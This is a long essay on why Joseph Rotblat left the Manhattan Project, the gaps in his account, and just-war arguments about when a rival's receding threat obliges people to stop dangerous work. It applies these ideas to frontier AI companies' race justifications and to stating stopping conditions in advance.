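# The duty to stop when the justifying threat recedes, from Rotblat to AI leaders

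## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave the Manhattan Project, and why is he compared with AI leaders?

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) was a Polish-born physicist who worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. He joined the project because he feared that Nazi Germany would have the weapon first. When he heard that the Germans were not building one, he asked to go home. He left in December 1944, about eight months before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. He later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

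Some leaders of artificial intelligence companies justify their work much as Rotblat justified his in 1939. They say that the technology is dangerous, but that they are building it because a rival would otherwise build it first. Rotblat's case is relevant to what they should do if the rival turns out not to be building it. However, he told his story forty years after the events, and historians have since found problems with his account.

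### The project and the fear behind it

The Manhattan Project, led by the United States with British and Canadian partners, produced the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, produced the enriched uranium and plutonium.

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, a process physicists call fission. Early in 1939 Rotblat, then in Warsaw, found by experiment that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Because neutrons can split other uranium atoms, one fission can set off others, and each of those can set off more. Rotblat calculated that the whole chain reaction could take less than a microsecond, fast enough for the energy released to cause an explosion. Several other physicists independently reached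 the same conclusion.

Rotblat was most alarmed that so much of the underlying work was German. The British were the first to pursue the idea seriously. A government group, the MAUD Committee, reported on the bomb in 1941, and the Department of Energy's short official biography, *Joseph Rotblat*, credits that report with helping to persuade the Americans to go ahead. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, and British scientists began moving to the American sites.

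### Rotblat's reasoning in 1939

At first Rotblat tried to ignore the idea of an atomic bomb, because he did not think weapons of mass destruction were part of a scientist's job. The Independent quotes him likening himself to someone who ignores the early signs of a fatal illness. But he kept worrying that German physicists might not share his scruples. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, which CNN broadcast in 1998 in its series on the Cold War, he said he had concluded that the Allies should build the bomb so that nobody would use it. He reasoned that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation could deter him, and the Allies would need their own bomb to make that threat.

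*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's transcript of his October 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, gives more of the story. Rotblat had his rationale ready but had not made up his mind. In August 1939 he was working in Liverpool under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and went back to Warsaw to fetch his wife, Tola, who was recovering from appendicitis and turned out to be too ill to travel. There he showed his rough calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, and asked whether he ought to work on a bomb. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with the physics. On the moral question, he told Rotblat to follow his own conscience, but added that he himself would not do it.

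Rotblat returned alone, on one of the last trains to cross Germany before the invasion of Poland. He had both the argument and the doubts before the war began, but the invasion made the danger feel close enough to override his doubts. Poland fell within weeks, and in November he went to Chadwick with a plan.

Rotblat's argument assumed that Germany could get a bomb and that the prospect of retaliation would deter Hitler from using it. His biographer Martin Underwood writes in *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) that Rotblat decided after Hiroshima that the second assumption had never been true, since Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. In 1944 Rotblat still relied on that assumption, but the assumption that Germany could get a bomb no longer held.

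In 1943 a policeman came to Rotblat's lodgings to process naturalisation papers that Rotblat had never applied for. Chadwick explained that the Quebec terms admitted only British subjects to the American project. Colleagues from abroad, including Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, became British almost immediately. Rotblat refused citizenship because he meant to return to Poland after the war. The team left without him, and about two weeks later Chadwick cabled that Groves had agreed to make an exception.

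### Los Alamos, 1944

Rotblat told Sherwin that he arrived in January 1944, but this is almost certainly wrong. Groves's appointment book shows that Rotblat was in the general's Washington office at 8.30 on the morning of 25 February, on his way to New Mexico. The historian Stan Norris pointed this out in a comment on Wellerstein's (2012) blog post about Rotblat, *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. An error of a month or so is not unusual after forty-five years, but it suggests that Rotblat's other dates may not be exact either.

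Rotblat's job was to measure the gamma rays that accompany fission, but he was struck by the size of the project. The war had hardly touched the American economy, and the project was getting everything it asked for. Even so, the Americans were still stuck on basic problems such as implosion, the use of shaped explosives to squeeze the bomb's core evenly. He told the National Security Archive interviewer that he saw as soon as he came that if the work was this hard for the Americans, Germany could hardly be managing it while losing the war. He stayed because he could not be sure that the Germans had not found a shortcut.

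Rotblat was lodging with the Chadwicks at Los Alamos, and Groves liked to eat there when he visited. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay, dates one of these dinners to March 1944 and reports Groves's remark that the "real purpose" of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but he felt that the remark betrayed an ally. Norris checked Groves's travel and suggests that the dinner took place during his visit of 25 to 29 March, when Rotblat would have been at Los Alamos for less than a month.

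Rotblat's accounts of Groves's remark differ, and in the essay he warns that Groves's exact words may have been different. The Department of Energy biography, drawing on a 1986 interview, has Groves call the Russians the "whole purpose" of the project, but Rotblat told Sherwin in 1989 that Groves had described this as one purpose among others. The first version implies that Groves never saw the German bomb as the reason for the work, whereas the second implies only that he thought a weapon built against one enemy would be useful against the next, an unsurprising view for a general. By Rotblat's account, neither he nor Chadwick replied, and he thought he might have mentioned the remark to one colleague, Martin Deutsch. The evidence for it is therefore Rotblat's word. Norris asked another of Rotblat's biographers, Andrew Brown, whether he believed the story, and Brown thought it not implausible.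 Wellerstein agreed, though he found it a little "too perfect".

Rotblat also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to his room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC news and sometimes stayed afterward. Bohr worried about a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat had been thinking about the Germans and very little about what would happen after the war.

When Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, Rotblat decided to leave and told him so. Chadwick had moved to Washington as head of the British mission and returned to Los Alamos from time to time. When Sherwin pressed him, Rotblat was certain that he had heard the news in October 1944, but the Department of Energy says it was November.

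Chadwick was unhappy about Rotblat's request to leave and warned of unpleasantness with the Americans. He took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the chief of intelligence at Los Alamos, who produced a thick dossier of supposed evidence that Rotblat was a Soviet spy. The theory was that he would return to England, fly to the Soviet-held part of Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him for months and noticed that he was meeting a woman in Santa Fe, whom the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* names as Elspeth Bobbs. Rotblat did meet her, but he wrote that the meetings had nothing to do with the project and that Chadwick had approved them, though they did break a security rule. The conversations in the file were largely invented, and the agents had supplied dates that he could disprove.

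De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he did, according to The New York Review of Books, whose contributor exchanged e-mails with Rotblat shortly before his death in 2005. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing the real reason he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared between Washington and New York, and he never got it back.

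### What the 1985 account leaves out

For four decades Rotblat published nothing about his reasons for leaving. He told Sherwin that he had not wanted to discuss them, and that he wrote *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) because John Holdren, a member of the editorial board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, made it a condition of a favour. Later retellings tend to drop the essay's opening warning that he had omitted the personal elements of the story, but that this "does not mean that they are unimportant".

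Brown has given the most weight to what Rotblat left out of his account. In a 2012 talk reported by Wellerstein, he argued that Rotblat was partly pushed out because of a dispute over French scientists. Groves had let some of them into the project at British insistence, but kept them in Canada and away from American data. After the liberation of France, they wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves objected, and the British and American governments quarrelled over it. Chadwick then had good reason to ease the tension by removing the non-British members of his delegation. Rotblat was a Polish citizen who had announced that he would take what he knew back to Poland, and the Red Army already held part of that country.

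The story is plausible, but the dates fit it only loosely. Wellerstein puts the start of the French quarrel in December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October or November, the quarrel cannot have prompted his request, although it may have made Chadwick readier to let him go. Chadwick's warning to Rotblat against leaving also does not sound like an attempt to ease him out. But Rotblat is the source for both the date of the request and the warning. Chadwick may also have agreed for reasons of his own. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) quotes a letter in which he saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in Rotblat's return to Liverpool, where nobody knew cyclotrons, the particle accelerators of the day, as well as Rotblat did. Perhaps Rotblat asked to leave and Chadwick agreed because it suited him.

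Brown concludes that the departure was "far more complicated" than the 1985 essay allows, "but no less noble". In *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience*, a review of Brown's biography, the historian of science Hoffmann (2012) complained that the book was closer to a hero's tale than to a critical biography. The essay probably is too simple, since even a biographer this sympathetic to Rotblat thinks so.

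Rotblat admitted to Sherwin that the cover story about Tola was partly true. Her last letter to him dates from December 1939, and for five years he did not know whether she was alive. In December 1944 he could still hope she was, which gave him good reason to want to be back in Europe, whatever the Germans were doing with uranium. In March 1945 he learned from his brother-in-law that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp.

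Rotblat's work after the war is harder to reconcile with his essay, in which he wrote that the bomb had led him to change the direction of his research completely, towards medicine. He did make that change, but only after about five years. Underwood's slides, *Joseph Rotblat’s return to Liverpool University*, list a memo on nuclear research that he wrote in February 1945, weeks after he got back, followed by five years of nuclear physics at Liverpool. None of that is bomb-making, but other items come closer. The Cambridge catalogue of his papers, *Nuclear physics and medical physics research, 1937*, describes wartime and post-war work on "Tube Alloys", the cover name of the British bomb project, as a large part of the nuclear material. Brown also found that Rotblat spent several years teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would go on to the British atomic programme, which fits poorly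 with his statement that only the fear of Germany could have brought him to such work.

Norris asked why Rotblat stayed for another eight months if the Groves remark was such a shock. Another reader answered with two quotations from Rotblat. One, from the CNN interview, is about the shortcut that he could not rule out. The other, which the *Bulletin* printed in 1996, says that Chadwick told Rotblat about the intelligence in late 1944 and that Rotblat asked to leave a few days later. Norris accepted that the news about Germany was the more likely reason Rotblat left. According to The New York Review of Books, Rotblat's e-mails of 2005 also said that he left because of the intelligence, though the remark had shocked him.

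This answers Norris, though it reflects somewhat badly on Rotblat. By his own account, he believed almost from the day he arrived that his reason for being there was weak, yet he kept working, unhappily, until someone told him that the reason was gone. He set himself a high bar for leaving, staying as long as a German shortcut was possible, even though it was unlikely.

Underwood's short article *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in the archive are inconsistent with some aspects of Rotblat's account, and considers how such contradictions could arise. Some mismatches are clear from the published record, such as the month he reached Los Alamos and the five years his account omits between his work on the bomb and his move into medicine. They look like an old man remembering a messy year as a simple decision, and don't suggest that he made up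 his reason for leaving.

### Was he the only one?

Almost every account of Rotblat calls him the only scientist who left, but the accounts differ on what he alone did. A library summary at Digital Commonwealth calls him the only scientist ever to quit the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy says, more carefully, that no other wartime scientist at Los Alamos left for moral reasons. The New York Review of Books adds the qualifier "as far as I know".

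The broadest version of the claim is surely wrong, since the project employed a great many people at several sites and some must have left for all sorts of reasons. The narrower claim about Los Alamos may well be right, but nobody can quite confirm it, because the records may hide why people left. Security officers ordered Rotblat to conceal his motive, and for forty years the official explanation for his departure was a family matter. If another physicist had left on the same terms and never written about it, the files would show a similar explanation. The evidence therefore supports calling Rotblat only "the only one known".

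The claim also leaves out people who never joined. Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* mentions Max Born and Lise Meitner, two leading physicists who refused to have anything to do with the wartime bomb. Their refusal was in one way more thorough than Rotblat's, because it did not depend on what Germany was doing. Rotblat joined for one stated reason and left when that reason no longer held, which is rarer and more relevant to people who have already started dangerous work.

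### What survives

Even if Brown is right that Rotblat was homesick, frightened for his wife in Poland, an embarrassment to Chadwick and already close to leaving, that would not affect the argument Rotblat gave. He had said that he would work on the bomb only because Germany might get one. Germany was not going to get one, so his reason for working on it had gone. Anyone can check that reasoning without knowing what else was on his mind in the autumn of 1944. A colleague who had joined for the same reason and heard the same news would have faced the same conclusion, whatever his personal circumstances.

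Rotblat's motives do matter when people cite him as proof that a scientist will stop when the reason runs out, because the strength of that example depends on how hard it was for him to leave. If his boss was glad to see him go and he longed to be in Europe anyway, his case shows less about willpower than the legend suggests. But he left under suspicion of espionage, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History records that the accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964. Rotblat himself ended the essay by admitting he could not guarantee that he would behave any differently in a similar situation.

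Most of his colleagues stayed, for reasons of their own, and Los Alamos tested the bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered.

### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could do enormous harm and even cause human extinction. The usual explanation for why they build it anyway is the worse-hands argument. In its simplest form, the argument is that someone will build this technology whether or not they do, and if they hold back, someone less responsible will have it first. It is better for them to have it first, so they should build it.

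Rotblat's argument was a little different. He claimed only that the Allies needed a bomb to counter Hitler's, not that they would be good owners of one. But both arguments depend on a justifying threat, a danger from a rival that serves as the reason for doing hazardous work oneself. Each argument therefore weakens if no rival is close to building the technology, or if the rivals turn out to be no worse than oneself.

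Soon after the war, Rotblat met a similar argument, that stopping would leave the weapon in worse hands. By Underwood's account, he proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons, and the harshest opposition came from left-wing physicists, among them Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell. They objected that the United States, in their view the worse hands, would keep its monopoly and dictate matters until the Soviets had the bomb too. Which hands are worse depends on who is speaking, and this is a current problem in AI, where each company can say the others are the worse hands.

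AI leaders repeatedly use three terms when they discuss slowing down. Pretraining is the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a large AI model, in which it learns general patterns from large amounts of text and other data. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, with people doing less and less of the work. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued in his essays for pacing, under conditions that depend partly on what rivals do.

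The comparison is inexact in at least one obvious way. Rotblat had a single rival, a state at war, and in 1944 his friend Chadwick told him that its programme had stopped. An AI company has several rivals, in more than one country, and they are plainly still at work. Its leaders can truthfully say that nobody has told them their rivals have stopped. But the reason they have chosen for their work would require them to act on such news if it came.

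## When does a threat stop justifying dangerous work?

In a passage of his 1985 essay that Miller (2005) reproduced in the blog post *Leaving Manhatten Project*, Rotblat wrote that the Allies needed the atomic bomb for the "sole purpose" of making sure that Germany would not use one. His justification for working on the bomb was therefore conditional, meaning that it held only while a stated fact about the world was true, in this case that Germany might get a bomb.

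The argument for stopping has four steps:

1. Building the weapon is wrong unless the work is necessary to meet a particular threat.
2. That threat has gone.
3. The work is therefore no longer necessary to meet it.
4. So the work must stop, unless something else justifies it.

People who cite a rival as their reason have usually accepted the first step already. If they thought the work was harmless, or worth its dangers for its own sake, they would not need to mention the rival. The second step is a question of fact, and people who agree about the ethics can still disagree about it. The last step allows the work to continue if it has another good justification, which may be a new one. But without the threat the work is wrong by default again, so whoever wants to continue has to supply that justification, and having already started does not count as one.

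### Two ways for a justification to fail

A defeater is a fact that would cancel the justification if it came to light. Some defeaters remove the reason to continue but leave the earlier work justified. If Germany had been close to a bomb in 1943 and had given up in 1944, Rotblat would have been right both to join and to leave. Other defeaters show that the justification never held. If Hitler could not be deterred, as Rotblat came to believe, his reason for joining was mistaken from the start.

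Rotblat's belief about the German programme may have been out of date when he acted on it. He said that the Germans had abandoned their project "a long time before" he heard about it. If so, the danger he was working against did not exist for some or all of his time at Los Alamos. In *Proportionality and Time* (2015), the philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes what is permissible given a person's evidence from what is permissible given the facts. Rotblat's work in mid-1944 may have been permissible given his evidence but wrong given the facts.

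A person who learns that a threat doesn't justify their dangerous work should stop, whether the justification lapsed recently or never held. If it lapsed, their judgment was sound until then, but if it never held, they were wrong about something important the whole time and should be more suspicious of the next reason that occurs to them.

### A simple model

The four-step argument treats the threat as either present or gone, but most threats shrink without disappearing. A rough inequality can handle the cases in between. Continue only if

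p × d × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the rival gets there first,
- d is the chance that your work prevents the harm that would follow,
- L is how much worse the result is in the rival's hands, and
- c is the expected harm of your own work, including accidents and whatever other people later do with it.

Suppose d = 0.5, L = 100 and c = 5. These numbers are invented, and the units can be any measure of harm. The left side is then 50 × p, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 0.1. The work passes the test if the rival has a 30% chance of getting there first (15 against 5), but fails if the chance is 1% (0.5 against 5). The table shows what happens when the other numbers change.

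| Case | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious rival | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Rival almost certainly out of the race | 0.01 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | No |
| Own work more dangerous than expected | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 20 | No |
| Own work would not prevent the harm | 0.3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Unlikely but monstrous rival | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 50 | 5 | Yes |

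Rotblat's decision to stay until late 1944 can be read more charitably as a case of the unlikely but monstrous rival. He thought a Nazi bomb would be a catastrophe, so even a small chance of a German shortcut might have been enough to keep him working. But anyone who wants to carry on can use the same reasoning if they describe the rival as bad enough. L is the easiest of the four numbers to inflate because nobody can measure it.

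Rotblat's estimate of p fell first because American progress was slow, and then again because of the intelligence reports. He also mentions growing evidence that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. That evidence lowers d, because a bomb that arrives after the war cannot deter Hitler, however hard the Germans are working on theirs.

### When the work itself becomes more dangerous

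A project can also fail the test because c has risen, even if the rival is as threatening as before. Groves's remark about the Soviets and Bohr's worry about an arms race gave Rotblat reason to raise his estimate of c, but he left only when p fell sharply.

Stopping because c has risen is harder to accept, since the rival may carry on and win, but it requires less information. The builders can study their own work directly, while the rival may be hiding everything. An AI company that finds its own systems behaving dangerously can tell that c has risen without knowing anything about its competitors.

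The usual reply, that stopping achieves nothing because the rival's version will be just as dangerous, is only sometimes right. If the rival's version is much more dangerous than one's own, L rises along with c and the work may still be justified. But if the danger lies in the technology itself, whoever builds it, then it matters less who gets there first. L shrinks while c grows, and both changes weaken the case for racing.

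The reason for stopping also determines when to reconsider. Someone who stopped because p fell should reconsider if the rival starts again, but someone who stopped because c rose should wait until the work is safer, unless news about the rival is bad enough to outweigh the new danger.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality tests only whether the work does more good than harm. The ethics of war calls this condition proportionality and adds a separate condition, necessity, which forbids harm if less harmful means would bring the same benefits (Hurka, 2014, *Proportionality and Necessity*). For the serious rival in the table, the work passes the inequality with 15 against 5. If sabotage or a treaty offered the same d of 0.5 at a c of 1, the work would still pass, but it would be unnecessary and therefore wrong.

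The work probably also has to do more than break even. McMahan says that harming people who are not liable to harm requires preventing a "substantially greater" harm to others. Suppose that means more than three times as great. With c at 5, the left side must then exceed 15, and the serious rival in the table no longer justifies the work. McMahan treats volunteers differently, because people may, at least up to a point, risk their own lives for others. This allows scientists to accept their own risk of radiation poisoning, but not to accept a risk on behalf of a city.

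The model also assumes that p depends only on the rival, but the builder's own project may be part of why the rival is hurrying. A builder who counts the rival's haste as a reason to continue should check how much of that haste would remain if the builder stopped.

### Does a just war stay just?

A closely related problem in the philosophy of war is whether to end a war already under way. Darrel Moellendorf, in *Jus ex Bello* (2008), observed that just war theorists had hardly noticed this question, though they had written about starting wars, fighting them and settling the peace afterwards. He called it *jus ex bello*. He works with four of just war theory's conditions for starting a war: a just cause, a likelihood of success, proportionality and last resort. He argues that a state may have to end a war that met all four at the start, even though it has not won, and that a state may be right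 to continue a war that failed one of them.

He defends the first claim by arguing that success is only ever probable, and improbable things happen. The original evidence may also have been incomplete through nobody's fault, and the fighting may reveal the mistake. He concludes that commitment to a war has to rest on continuing assessment.

The philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that there is only one question, whether fighting is justified, and that one must ask it constantly. Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, answers that "should we start?" and "should we continue?" can have different answers for the same war. The dispute hardly matters for dangerous work, because on either view, the answer someone gave when they joined does not settle whether they should stay. Moellendorf disagrees more seriously with Michael Walzer, who wrote that resistance to aggression is "always justified". If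 aggression were enough to justify resistance, a defensive war would remain justified for as long as the aggressor was a threat. Moellendorf replies that this would allow hopeless wars, and wars whose harm to civilians far exceeds any benefit. The claim that dangerous work is acceptable for as long as any rival exists has the same flaw, because it leaves out the work's chance of success and the harm it may do.

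In *War Exit*, Fabre (2014) argues that a state that has achieved its aim, and so no longer has a just cause, has a prima facie duty to stop fighting. If the Allies were fighting to defeat Nazism, they had this duty to seek an end to the war with Germany once the Nazi regime had fallen. Because the duty is only prima facie, other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a new just cause might have appeared during the war.

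Fabre sets a strict test for continuing a war for a smaller aim. A country that went to war to recover all the land an invader had taken might find that it can recover only 90% of it. The country may fight on if recovering that much would have been a good enough reason to start the war. If not, it has a prima facie duty to stop. A scientist can apply the same test by asking whether they would have joined for the reason they now give for staying.

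Moellendorf adds that when the cause changes, the other conditions need checking again, because the original assessments of success and proportionality referred to the old cause. He uses the Iraq war as an example. Even if neither the search for weapons of mass destruction nor regime change was a just cause, preventing the collapse of the Iraqi state might have been one years later. He does not claim that this was enough to justify continuing the war. The new aim would also have to be achievable and important enough to justify the harm of pursuing it.

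People doing dangerous work risk demanding too much certainty before they stop. *Ending war short of victory*, an article in *Ethics* (2015), starts from the idea that only a clear and durable victory could justify the suffering of war, and observes that this logic leads to a war of annihilation. A weapons project that will stop only when its rival can never start again has much the same problem, because no rival can prove that.

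Stopping can do harm too. Moellendorf discusses a case from David Rodin in which a man wrongfully dangles someone out of a window, repents, and finds that he is too weak to pull the victim in. He must not let go. Rodin concludes that the man does wrong whether he holds on or lets go. Moellendorf thinks that holding on has become a rescue and is no longer wrong, just as it would not be wrong for a passer-by who had grabbed the victim. The example shows why a duty to stop is not always a duty to leave at once. Moellendorf's principles for ending an unjust war are to end it as quickly as is reasonably possible and to limit the harm done in ending it. For a laboratory, this could mean staying to secure the plutonium, but it would not mean finishing the bomb.

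### Do past costs count?

By the time a threat recedes, a project has usually required great sacrifices. McMahan compares two views of how past harm affects whether continuing a war is justified. On the Quota View, the initial judgment limits the total harm the war may cause. On the Prospective View, only future harm counts.

In his test case, a just cause is worth the lives of at most 1,000 soldiers on the just side and 1,000 innocent civilians. The state reaches both limits without winning. Reliable evidence now indicates that it can win with no more than 500 further deaths of each kind. The Prospective View implies that the state may continue, whereas the Quota View implies that it must stop, even if victory required the death of only one more bystander.

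McMahan was attracted to the Quota View until the philosopher Victor Tadros persuaded him to give it up. In the argument, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Assume that saving the five could justify killing two people but not three. The bystander pulls the switch, which malfunctions and kills two people standing nearby. She repairs it in time to try again. If she does, her efforts will have killed three people in all, which is over the limit. But she is still choosing between one life and five, and McMahan thinks she may pull the switch. A second bystander who took over would surely be allowed to, and it seems odd that the answer should depend on who pulls it. Similarly, a new state could enter the war and win it with 500 deaths of each kind. If the new state may do that, so may the original one.

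Moellendorf is not persuaded. Someone who thinks the earlier deaths count will describe the second pull as killing three to save five, and the example gives them no reason to change their mind. He also points out that the switch could keep failing and each new attempt would be permissible under the Prospective View, so there is no limit to the number of people one may kill to save five. Fabre makes a similar complaint about a war that is worth up to 15,000 lives, has already killed 10,000 people and would take 8,000 more lives to win. Continuing would exceed the limit by 3,000 deaths. The limit protected those 3,000 people at the start, and they have lost that protection only because the war went badly.

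McMahan argues that, in practice, a government that keeps revising its forecasts is almost certainly incompetent or biased, so each failure is a reason to trust its next forecast less. Before long, the discounted forecast will no longer justify going on. In theory, though, he accepts that going on could be justified even after many failures. He imagines a government that has a 99.99% chance of saving a life by spending one penny, but has somehow failed 10 billion times and spent $100 million. If the odds on the next attempt really are still 99.99%, he thinks it should spend another penny.

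According to Uzan (2020), the debate has settled into four camps, which Tadros (2018), in *Past Killings and Proportionality in War*, labelled the Quota, Prospect, Addition and Discount views. Bazargan-Forward, in *Israel, Hamas, and "Blowback"*, argues that some of the past bears directly on the future. How bad a new harm is for an innocent person can depend on what that person has already suffered and who was responsible. It also matters whether those who now say they must cause harm could have avoided the need by acting differently earlier. A builder who helped start a race should therefore not describe it as something that merely happened to them.

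Once the threat that justified the work is gone, it makes no difference whether we accept the Quota View or the Prospective View. The Prospective View is very permissive, but even under it, work is justified only if its future benefit outweighs its future harm. If there is nothing left to prevent, the work has no benefit, and even a small further harm is too much. Whether past harm counts matters only when the threat is real and meeting it has done more harm than anyone expected.

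McMahan does suggest one reason past losses might favour continuing, which is that achieving a just cause can partly redeem the deaths of those who fought for it. Fabre replies that if redemption is itself a reason to kill, soldiers may kill people for the sake of the dead, which protects nobody, and that if it counts only when the original cause already justifies the killing, it adds nothing. Even if McMahan is right, redemption requires achieving the original aim. Completing the bomb in 1945 could not redeem the years spent trying to deter a German one, because there was no longer a German bomb to deter.

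### James Franck's condition

At least one scientist, James Franck, set a condition before he joined the project. Franck was a German physicist and Nobel laureate who had worked on poison gas in the First World War and had resigned his professorship in 1933 in protest at the Nazi laws against Jews. After Pearl Harbor, Arthur Compton asked him to run the chemistry division of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was developing the technology to produce plutonium. *James Franck* (von Hippel, 2010) reports that he agreed on the condition that, when the bomb was ready, if nobody else had developed one first, he could present his views on its use to someone at the highest level of policymaking.

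Von Hippel, who is Franck's grandson, paraphrases the condition, citing A. K. Smith's 1965 history of the scientists' movement, so not much should be inferred from the exact wording. But it is clear enough that Franck saw that the case for using the bomb would be different if no enemy had one, and that he said so years before anyone knew whether one did. He asked only for a hearing and did not say that he would stop work, so this was not a stopping condition, which is a rule that the work stops if a given thing is observed.

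By June 1945 the condition applied. Franck wrote in a memorandum that the explosive had not been ready in time for use against Germany and would probably not be needed to defeat Japan. A committee he chaired turned this into the Franck Report, which recommended demonstrating the bomb over an uninhabited area. On 12 June he took the report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Von Hippel says Stimson was out of town, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that he was in Washington and that an aide lied to Franck about it. Franck saw an assistant instead, and Compton attached a note criticising the report for neglecting the lives the bomb might save.

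Franck's idea did reach senior officials. Compton had raised it on 31 May with the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on nuclear matters, and the committee asked its scientific panel whether any demonstration was likely to end the war. The panel, made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, reported on 16 June that they could not devise one. So the proposal was considered, though Franck did not get the hearing he had asked for. He had named the right fact in advance, but had asked only for a hearing if it proved true.

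### Should people name their stopping conditions in advance?

The simplest argument for a duty to name defeaters is that conditional justifications already imply them. Someone who says "I am doing this only because of the rival" has claimed that some news about the rival would make them stop. The duty only requires them to say what that news is and how sure of it they would need to be. If they cannot think of any such news, the rival is not really their reason.

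It also matters when the standard of proof is set. By the time the evidence arrives, people have careers, friends and years of effort tied up in the work, and they can easily raise the standard without noticing. If Rotblat had written in 1943, "I will leave if a German bomb looks unlikely," then by his own account he should have left within weeks of reaching Los Alamos. If he had written, "I will leave when I know that they have stopped," he could have stayed until the end of 1944 without breaking his rule. Nobody can say which rule he would have chosen, and he may not have known either.

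A written condition also lets other people check whether it has been met. McMahan's remedy for repeated miscalculation is to trust each new forecast less than the one before, which works only if somebody has kept the old forecasts. Earlier claims about a rival need to be kept for the same reason.

The most obvious objection is that nobody can foresee everything. In 1939 Rotblat could hardly have listed a general's remark over dinner, or a war that ended before the bomb was ready. A short list might even do harm if people treated it as complete and ignored other dangers. The answer is to treat the list as a minimum. The work stops if anything on the list happens, but until then it still has to pass the ordinary test.

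A harder problem is that companies can game the condition. A company that promises to stop if its nearest rival falls a year behind can choose how to measure that gap or which rival counts. A precise condition is easier to check, but also easier to satisfy on paper. Still, a company with no stated condition has no need to game one, and if a company does manipulate its stated condition, outsiders can at least point to what it promised.

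Published conditions also give information to rivals. If a government announces that it will stop when the enemy's programme looks dead, the enemy has a reason to make its programme look dead. The older law of war would not have condemned this deception. Moellendorf quotes the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who held that one may deceive an enemy with "false or fictitious stories" but not with promises. The risk of deception is a good reason to keep some conditions about p confidential, though not a reason to have none. Franck told Compton his condition and did not need to tell the Germans. The risk is a much weaker objection to publishing conditions about c. A rival can gain little from knowing that a laboratory will stop if its own safety tests fail, unless the rival can interfere with the tests.

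On balance, people who justify dangerous work by a rival's threat have a modest duty to say which facts would end that justification and roughly how sure of those facts they would need to be. They should say this to someone who is free to hold them to it. The duty grows stronger as more of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it.

That leaves the question of whether they may change the conditions later. McMahan considers a similar worry, which he credits to David Wasserman, that planning to exceed one's own limit looks like bad faith. McMahan thinks such planning can be sensible, and compares it to a switch operator learning to repair a switch that has failed once before and will almost certainly never fail again. But he says that if the chance of needing the plan is more than slight, the war was probably disproportionate to begin with. A similar rule seems right for stopping conditions.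 Someone who revises a condition while the threshold is still far off, and explains why, may have learned something, but if they revise it just as the evidence is about to meet it, other people should assume that the old condition reflected their honest judgment.

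## How can anyone know that a rival's programme no longer threatens?

In the autumn of 1944, Chadwick told Rotblat that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Germany had by then been out of the race for more than two years, and British intelligence had thought so for most of a year. The Allies became confident only gradually that there was no German bomb, and some people learned this much earlier than others.

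### The German decision of 1942

The German programme was serious at first. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, it began with a secret conference in April 1939, and by October 1940 the physicist Werner Heisenberg was running reactor experiments comparable to Enrico Fermi's in New York. In January 1941 a colleague, Walter Bothe, miscalculated and ruled out graphite as a material for slowing neutrons. That left heavy water, which was expensive and came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. The Germans also concluded, correctly, that enriching uranium would be extremely expensive.

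Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022) gives three reasons why Germany decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the same workers and raw materials. Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. Small-scale research continued, but when Germany surrendered, its physicists were still trying to start the self-sustaining chain reaction that Fermi had achieved in December 1942.

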